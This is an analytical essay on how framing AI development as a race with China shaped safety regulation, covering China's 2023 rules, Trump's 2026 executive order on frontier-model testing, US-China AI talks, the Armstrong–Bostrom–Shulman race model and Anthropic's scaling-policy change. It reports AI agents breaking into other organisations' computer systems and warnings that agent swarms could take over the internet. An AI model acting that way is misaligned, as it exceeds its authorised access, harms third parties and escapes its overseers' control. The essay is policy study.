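The best example is China's regulation of generative AI in 2023. In April the Cyberspace Administration, which polices the Chinese internet, published a draft that required developers to guarantee that all their training data and all their models' answers were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version in July dropped the requirement and adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The country's economic planning commission signed it second, after the Cyberspace Administration, and Chinese officials watch the order of signatures closely as a sign of which agency has influence. A leading legal scholar summed up the mood in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

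Officials in China also came to describe the drawback of a rule as falling behind in the race, and an economic body gained influence over the rule. The government postponed a comprehensive AI law as well. But most of these rules dealt with political content, and concern about catastrophic risk was growing at the time, with experts close to the government beginning to write about loss of human control. Loosening these rules therefore did not displace catastrophic risk, which had never had much of a place on China's policy agenda.

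Singer and Sheehan describe the period after DeepSeek released R1 as a crossroads, because the Chinese leadership's confidence has returned while the economy remains weak. There are signs of tighter control. Regulators adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to surrender their passports. Around the time of R1's release, sixteen companies announced safety commitments similar to those companies elsewhere had made in Seoul in 2024, and a few weeks later a new association presented itself as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. In April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks. But venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, which gives the leadership a reason to be lenient with them.

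The theory is plausible, but it rests on only four periods. In the first three, the economy and the leadership's confidence pointed in the same direction, so nobody can tell from those years which mattered more. The theory also allows for either outcome since 2025, so it will be hard to prove wrong for a while.

The United States fits the pattern only partly. Biden signed his AI order in 2023, when American companies were clearly ahead, as Singer and Sheehan's account of China might suggest. But Trump revoked it before the shock of DeepSeek's R1, when most Americans in the field still thought their lead was comfortable, so the change in policy followed the election rather than a competitive shock. If the pattern does apply to both countries, such a shock could make one government relax its rules just as the other gains the confidence to tighten its own, which would make common rules harder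 to negotiate.

### The case against sacrificing rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls the displacement of safety rules the "Regulation Sacrifice". Supporters of this policy believe that the national security gain from an extra month of speed outweighs any risk that oversight would remove, so a country should win first and regulate later. Abiri assumes the race is real and argues that the policy would still make the United States less safe. In his view, it makes sense only if the winner can keep a lead, safety rules cause serious delay, and getting there first makes the country safer overall.

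Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is that Chinese models have caught up quickly. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, even though American private investment in AI that year was $109 billion, almost twelve times China's $9.3 billion. Knowledge spreads through published models, leaks and researchers who change jobs, and the price of running a model of a given quality fell about 280-fold in two years.

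The exam results probably overstate the change, since the best models from both countries were scoring close to full marks by then and had little room to differ. The main point is still sound, and the small gap between the best American and Chinese models in 2026 supports it. One important exception is that a lead of a few months might be enough if AGI let its inventor pull away from everyone else. People who believe this won't find a history of narrowing gaps very reassuring.

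Abiri is less convincing on delay. He argues that good regulation often speeds companies up, but most of his examples come from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut the time they needed for approval by 40 per cent. The American drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the system. Both examples compare a well-run regulator with a slow one, so they don't show that companies would be slower with no regulator at all, which is what an opponent of AI rules would propose. Companies in the British scheme also attracted more investment, but they may already have been better companies.

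He concedes that bad regulation can be expensive, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, a banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis that raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. He borrows Anu Bradford's argument that Europe's technology gap has more to do with shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration than with digital regulation. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that weakening the AI Act will do much for European growth. An estimate of how long the tests in Biden's order or SB 53 take would have helped his case more.

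The last and most important part of Abiri's argument is that a rule making it harder for terrorists to get help with a biological weapon protects Americans whoever is ahead in the AI race, and removing it helps terrorists immediately. If other countries respond by removing their own rules, everyone is more exposed, which is why the title echoes nuclear deterrence. The argument works well for dangers that cross borders, but less well for rules that mainly serve other purposes, such as fairness in hiring. Abiri tends to write as if all regulation were the same.

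He also presents Beijing as sacrificing regulation to compete, but later calls the idea of an unregulated Chinese AI industry largely a myth. The two claims are in slight tension, but both can be true, because China softened its rules in 2023 and still had stricter ones than the United States. The Chinese case therefore supports his argument about delay more than his claim that everyone is deregulating.

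### Whether lighter rules were justified anyway

Many opponents of Biden's order would say that they opposed it because it was bad policy, and that the race had little to do with their opposition. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer objected that the White House had tried to make AI law "by executive decree". Congress had never voted on requiring AI companies to report to the government. Someone could support that requirement and still object to imposing it without Congress.

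The order also covered far more than catastrophic risk. Defense One (2024) reported that it led to guidance on the government's own use of AI and a rule against discrimination in health programmes. Republicans who disliked those parts had an ordinary political reason to revoke the whole order, and the party's platform suggests that this was their reason. Similarly, a start-up with ten employees has good reason to worry about 50 different state laws, regardless of what China does.

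Abiri doesn't really answer these objections, because they aren't claims about national security. But they don't justify everything Trump did. Thierer's complaint is a reason for Congress to pass a law on testing. The fear of a patchwork is a reason for one national standard, which could be strict. Disliking diversity rules is no reason to stop companies from telling the government that a model can help someone make a pathogen. SB 53 also requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety plan, so the start-up with ten employees doesn't have to.

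## When a sudden advance is read as a danger instead of a contest

A crisis can lead rivals to cooperate instead of competing harder. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within a year, they had set up a direct link between their leaders and banned nuclear tests except underground. Something a little similar happened with AI in 2026. President Trump had spent the previous year removing AI rules, but after two alarms about American models, he signed an order on testing them and opened talks with China.

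### The Cuban missile crisis and the agreements of 1963

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 photographed missile sites under construction in Cuba, within range of Washington. President Kennedy learned of them two days later and kept the news secret for six days while he and a small group of advisers decided what to do.

American officials could easily have treated the missiles in Cuba as one more Soviet lead to overcome. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the missiles substantially changed the military balance and wanted to bomb them. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought they didn't change it at all. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, partly because it gave Khrushchev time to back down, and announced it on television on 22 October.

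The worst day was 27 October. A Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot without permission from Moscow, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. American destroyers dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. That evening Kennedy's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed their missiles. He added that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months, as long as Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next day. Because the promise about Turkey stayed secret, most Americans heard that their country had won a contest, although both leaders had privately come to treat the danger as shared.

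During the crisis, messages travelled slowly. One long letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in English, and Dobrynin later recalled handing his telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It used teleprinters because written messages gave translators time and were harder to misunderstand than a telephone call. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were suddenly flying towards the fighting.

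The test ban took longer. American, Soviet and British negotiators had been discussing one since 1958 but could not agree on inspections, which seemed necessary because a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev was offering two or three. That summer they agreed to leave out underground tests and ban the rest. Each country could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, under water or in space from outside the others' borders, so the treaty they signed on 5 August needed no inspectors.

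Restraint was possible partly because the same events had frightened both leaders, who could see that they were losing control of their own forces. They could also draw on existing proposals. The test ban talks were five years old, an American magazine editor had been campaigning for a hotline since 1960, and parents had worried for years about radioactive fallout in milk. Both agreements also required little sacrifice, since neither country had to give up weapons or rely on the other's word.

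But the crisis did not end the arms race. Both countries tested nuclear weapons underground for decades, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, reportedly warned an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again.

### Mythos and the order Trump postponed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can use to break into computers. The software's maintainers can use the same discoveries to repair it, so it matters a great deal who gets such a model first. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic said Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public.

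Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* that banks were among the first to worry about Mythos and that Trump's officials talked about it repeatedly. Some cybersecurity experts told Reuters (2026) that fears of unchecked hacking were overstated. But the administration was concerned enough to start planning a review of frontier models before their release, similar to what Biden had required and Trump had cancelled.

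Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, recalls that some officials early on compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. By 20 May, the plan was a voluntary arrangement between developers and the government, according to two people familiar with the draft who spoke to Reuters.

Trump had invited AI executives to the Oval Office on the afternoon of 21 May for the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. That morning he told reporters that he had postponed the signing because he didn't like parts of the order. He said the United States was leading China and everybody else, and he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". He also worried that the order might be a "blocker" while AI was bringing in investment and jobs, according to Broadband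 Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

Semafor reported that Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, who was no longer Trump's AI adviser, had pushed against the order. Lennett describes an overnight pressure campaign in which Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". The three men's companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Trump did not say which parts he objected to. Reuters also mentions a more ordinary worry in the industry, that the reviews would delay new models and reduce profits, which would give a company good reason to talk to Trump about China.

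He signed a revised order on 2 June, this time in private. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable changes from the draft.

| | Draft, May 2026 | Signed order, 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of review | Government access for up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
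| Scope | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | Same |
| Legal force | Voluntary, with an explicit ban on reading it as a licensing system | Same |
| Role of the federal standards institute | Its director advises directly | Its director advises through the commerce secretary |

The *New York Times* had reported a range of 14 to 90 days for the draft. According to BGR, some people in the industry had asked for 14 days.

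In the signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), Trump told several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then offer the government early access to such a model, and together they choose which trusted partners get it next. The aim is for banks, hospitals and utilities to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share the vulnerabilities they find and agree on which to repair first.

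The period was cut from 90 days to 30, but both figures are maximums in a voluntary scheme, so a developer could offer a week or nothing under either version. The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before its public release. The narrow scope probably matters more than the shorter period. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered model, and neither would one that its developers had trouble controlling.

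Opinions of the order differed widely. Cameron called it a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach, while Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, by contrast, called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction" that would give officials more ways to control AI. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. This slightly overstates the change, because the renamed safety institute had kept its voluntary testing agreements in 2025, but the classified tests and the NSA's role were new.

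Race framing delayed the order by twelve days and shortened the review, but did not block it from being signed. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing and "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". It is less clear whether race framing had already weakened the plan before May. Officials stopped talking about an "FDA for AI" at some point, and the draft already excluded licensing when the overnight campaign began.

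Trump used race framing both to postpone the order and to justify it. The order begins by praising the American lead and the removal of "overly burdensome regulation", and promises to strengthen "our global AI dominance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists keeping the lead among the order's purposes. This language may have made it easier for Trump to sign an order so close to a policy he had revoked.

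*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the same month, the administration banned two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The United States has no AI safety law, so officials relied on export control law, using a power meant to keep technology from rivals to impose an emergency restriction on an American company. They did so soon after Trump had signed an order saying that nothing in its review scheme authorised compulsory licensing.

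### The calls to slow down

From July 2026, OpenAI and then other laboratories reported that their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computer systems (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Calls to slow down included an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and, on 12 September, a long essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

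Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted the leading companies to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He thought one company acting alone would not be enough, so he also asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and to negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. This was quite a change of emphasis, as he had spent years arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China.

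Several of Amodei's competitors supported him, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Trump refused, telling reporters that the United States was leading China "and frankly I want to keep it that way". On 14 September, in a phone call broadcast at a conference in Los Angeles, he told Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, that the warnings were a hoax and that robots would not take over the world. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

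Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to hold back newer competitors. Trump feared the same regulation could bankrupt the leading companies, and it is hard to see how it could both bankrupt and protect them. Sacks made a better argument when he wrote that a company can slow down without permission if it thinks its unreleased models are too dangerous. He added that it has a selfish reason to do so, because it could face huge legal claims if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack. This argument works for dangers from a company's own product, but it doesn't answer Amodei's worry that a rival would build the dangerous system anyway.

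Race framing was one of Trump's two reasons for refusing. The other was that he thought the danger was a hoax, so he would have had no reason to slow down even without China as a rival. Congress was also divided, with midterm elections less than seven weeks away, and its leaders had no firm plan. Race framing probably helped block federal support for a slowdown, but no bill was close to passing.

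Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a much milder agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, although Trump called it morally binding. It does not limit how fast a company may develop AI, although such a limit was Amodei's main request. On the same day Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Race framing seems to have determined what the accord left out, but Trump had also preferred voluntary measures in June, and might have done so without a rival.

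### The talks with China

While Trump was calling the danger a hoax, his officials were preparing to discuss it with China. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, reported on 16 September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was willing to discuss shared risks at talks that weekend. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the result the two countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden's officials had discussed AI risks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

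Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and by 26 September the White House had announced that the two countries would set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents (Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It had also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

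Trump's refusal to slow down is compatible with his agreement to the incident channel, because the channel slows neither country down, just as the hotline did not require either superpower to give up missiles. The channel is also useful because the two countries are rivals. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into the network of a Chinese electricity company, Chinese officials who found the American software might reasonably conclude that the US government had attacked them. Friendly countries would resolve this with a telephone call, but rivals need an arrangement in advance. Bessent made much the same argument in a speech on 10 November, saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

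He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he said Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet again, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent's Treasury had helped write the rule, so he was tightening the restrictions while in charge of the talks.

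Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Earlier that day, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he admitted that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

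Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, because superintelligence might be "too super". This was very different from what he had said in September, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when negotiations would happen or how the rules would apply. The change may also have had domestic causes. Technology outages had just led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters in both parties had shown in the midterms that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres.

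The most definite result concerned weapons. Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own and that a human should always take part in the decision. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentions this. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that by the end of November neither government had explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. They had also not settled what counts as a major military action.

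This agreement is needed because the two armies compete, although Bessent insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition" and neither country has to stop developing anything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. If each side expects the other to save seconds by leaving people out of decisions, each has a reason to do the same, which creates a security dilemma. An agreement could help both, but it is much harder to verify than the 1963 test ban. Other countries can detect traces of an explosion in the atmosphere, but nobody outside a command post can tell whether an officer made a decision or merely pressed a button to approve the computer's recommendation.

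Race framing limited what the talks with China covered but did not prevent them, and rivalry was one of the reasons for holding them. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent argued in November that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chips also remained in dispute, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions could strain the whole relationship. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

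### Why these alarms differed from R1

After the alarm over R1, American politicians mostly asked for ways to compete harder, but the alarms of 2026 led at least some of them to ask for testing and talks.

| | Missiles in Cuba, 1962 | DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Intrusions by AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose technology | Soviet | Chinese | American | American |
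| Who was visibly threatened | People in both countries | Nvidia's shareholders and American AI companies | Banks, hospitals and others with vulnerable software | Organisations whose systems the agents entered |
| Remedy at hand | Test ban talks and hotline proposals | Data centres, deregulation, legislation, separation from China | Voluntary testing before release | A slowdown that rivals would have to join |
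| Who spoke first | Kennedy, after six days of secrecy | American executives and investors | Anthropic | The companies involved |

The nationality of the model is the most obvious difference. Mythos increased the American lead, so nobody in Washington could treat it as a defeat, and people could ask what it might do. Liu and Widder observe that every major Chinese release since R1 has instead prompted the question of who is winning. But the Cuban missile crisis shows that a rival's action can also lead to restraint, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had raised safety worries too. There has been no Chinese equivalent of Mythos, which would be a better test of how much nationality matters.

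The victims also differed. R1 cost investors a lot of money but did not put anyone's bank account at risk. A model that can break into banks threatens people who don't care which country built it, and banks have influence in Washington. The banks' alarm may help explain why Trump put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse.

How much a remedy required seems to have mattered at least as much as the framing. After Mythos, the government could adopt voluntary testing in weeks because it had done something similar before and the testing required little of anyone. The agent intrusions were arguably a better reason for alarm, since systems had done harm and not merely shown that they could. But a joint slowdown needed agreement among competing companies and then among governments, and nobody had a plan that was ready to sign. The government did adopt the accord and the incident channel that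 autumn, but these required about as little as the June order.

Who explained each event to the public also mattered. Many of the first people to interpret R1 for Americans wanted to build more AI or had invested in it. Mythos's developer said its own model was dangerous and gave up some sales by holding it back, which is more convincing than a warning about somebody else's product. The warning was also good publicity for a powerful model. By September, when the heads of several companies were giving similar warnings, Sacks could say they were only protecting themselves.

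Kennedy had six days to decide what the missiles in Cuba meant before anyone else could explain them to the public. Under the June order, the NSA might get up to 30 days with a new model before even trusted partners see it, which could give officials time to prepare an explanation and a response. But this applies only to models that developers volunteer. A Chinese company that publishes its weights overnight, as DeepSeek did, gives American officials no time to prepare.

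## How belief in a race can weaken safety

In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow down together, because competitors may overtake a company that slows down alone. The same worry can make a careful company cut back on safety. How far it cuts depends on how close it thinks its rivals are and how much it minds losing to them. A competitive shock changes how close rivals seem, and race framing changes how much companies mind losing, so either can make AI more dangerous even if the technology stays the same.

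### A leader and a follower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a competition between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. A team's speed is its capability minus s, and the fastest team finishes first. The winning team's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

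A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − D, which is then its chance of success. If the follower holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. The follower therefore gains by undercutting the leader whenever

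s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can stay in front only if its safety level is no higher than D/e or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues state this limit, which follows from the values they give to each outcome.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level as high as 0.6 and still win. If it chose 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5, and would do better that way than by holding back for a payoff of 0.4. The table shows what happens when the lead shrinks or enmity rises.

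| Situation | Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| After a competitive shock | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| After race framing | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| After both | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

These numbers illustrate the formula and aren't forecasts. Nobody knows how much speed developers really gain by cutting safety work, and some of that work, such as making a model follow instructions, also improves the product.

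In the paper, the teams know the true lead, but real companies and governments have to act on the lead they believe in. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 but thinks the lead is only 0.1, it will cut its safety to 0.2 when it could have won at 0.6. The missile gap was a similar mistake about who was ahead.

People have talked as though they had an enmity of 1, extreme as that may sound. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race could reason similarly. Taken literally, the slogan implies an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model.

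### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues found that more knowledge about teams' capabilities often makes disaster more likely. They compared teams that know no one's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
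|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell whether a small cut in safety would put it ahead. The cut only slightly improves its chance of winning, and it makes the team's AI more dangerous if the team would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk. When every team's capability is public, a team just behind the leader knows exactly how much safety to give up to get ahead, and the leader has to respond.

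Teams in the model are always safest when they know nothing about themselves or their rivals, but more knowledge does not always make them less safe. In the table, at an enmity of 0.5, teams that know about everyone are safer than teams that know only about themselves. Public tests of AI models may therefore do more good between rivals who get on reasonably well than between enemies.

More competitors usually increase the danger. In the model, when teams know nothing and have an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent with five such teams, compared with 50 per cent with two. DeepSeek's R1 could also have increased the risk by convincing American companies that they had another serious competitor.

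Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could do much to change what teams know. They preferred to reduce enmity by building trust or merging projects, and they noted that secrecy makes trust harder to build. They also suggested that teams could agree to be safer than competition would otherwise allow, but their model does not cover such agreements because each team in it sets its own safety level independently.

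In later models, safety is less of a sacrifice that each team makes alone. *Who's Driving?* (2025) describes safety work that developers can share and that becomes more valuable as more of them take part. Each developer can then do better by cooperating than by defecting, although the proposal also relies on automated deterrence to keep everyone cooperating.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a different model, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer is safe as long as its most capable AI stays below the level it knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level, so the developer needs time as well as caution. It also needs to be able to stop, since discovering that its next AI is too dangerous does little good if competition forces it to build that AI anyway.

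### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's change to its safety policy in February 2026 is an example of this pressure. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company said it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

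GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's main reason for easing its safety restrictions as a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every leading developer does, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies might take the lead. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

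This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict. Anthropic tied its caution to the size of its lead, and its belief that a less responsible winner would be worse for the world is a kind of enmity, though more public-spirited than the word suggests.

But the new policy also committed Anthropic to publishing plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models, with some outside review. And in April 2026, two months after dropping the promise, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Withholding a finished model is a smaller sacrifice than stopping work on the next one, since the company can keep using the finished model, but it shows that competition hadn't removed all of Anthropic's caution. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, and the policy still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

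The change is also weak evidence about fear of China, because Anthropic's closest competitors are American. Those competitors really were close, so the change does not show that a mistaken belief weakened safety.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on racing. In his chapter, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said they might relax their safeguards if others did. He also found that outside testers were getting a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

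Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of this, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known problems before release. He mentions a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. This suggests that competition contributed to the hurry, but a few bad releases can't show how much.

### Whether China is racing to build AGI

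If race framing raises the risk, it matters whether the race with China is real. The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about adopting AI, although the heads of several Chinese laboratories say they want to build AGI.

Chinese AI companies' spending is hard to reconcile with a sprint towards AGI. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in all, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also mean something different by AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, doubts that ever larger language models will achieve it, and he and the computer scientist Andrew Yao both think AGI needs a body that acts in the physical world. The Chinese term is also closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like an end point. An American official who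 reads that a Chinese laboratory is pursuing AGI may therefore misunderstand what it is trying to build.

China is not spending like a country in a race to AGI, but its low spending doesn't fully distinguish a lack of interest from a lack of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less money, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power. A supporter of export controls could argue that the controls are working and that China would race if it could.

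Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones on much smaller budgets, so they can evidently do so without a national programme to get ahead. oiip describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models, many of them Chinese, keep catching up within months. Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower can read published research and train on a leading model's answers. The small gap between American and Chinese models therefore does not show that China has such a programme.

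Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way in either country. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies still published many of the leading models. Movement may already be getting harder, since a few DeepSeek employees have reportedly had to give up their passports. In 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The belief that China is a close and ambitious competitor fits the facts well, but the public evidence doesn't support the belief that its government is racing to build AGI first.

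### How a mistaken belief could come true

Suppose the Chinese government isn't trying to build AGI, but American officials think it is. They restrict chip sales, pay for larger data centres and announce that the United States must dominate AI. Chinese officials now see a rival that wants dominance and may soon be able to achieve it. They start a secret AGI programme and stop their researchers from travelling. American intelligence discovers the programme and reports, by now correctly, that China is racing.

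AI is especially prone to the security dilemma. Kreps, a political scientist, explains in her chapter that states assume the worst when they can't tell whether a rival's new capability is for attack or defence. Satellites could eventually count Soviet missile launchers, but progress in AI depends on data, code and privately owned computers that outsiders can't easily inspect.

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a country that races can push its rival into racing by giving it a reason to fear domination and by making it less likely to believe that both could hold back. Racing may also weaken people in the rival country who want restraint. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose first line was about a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told one meeting there that this made things very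 hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes a snowball effect in which American technology controls and Chinese responses drive each other, but a dispute over chips is not yet a race to AGI. China may never start the feared AGI programme. If it does, it will be almost impossible to prove that it wouldn't have done so anyway.

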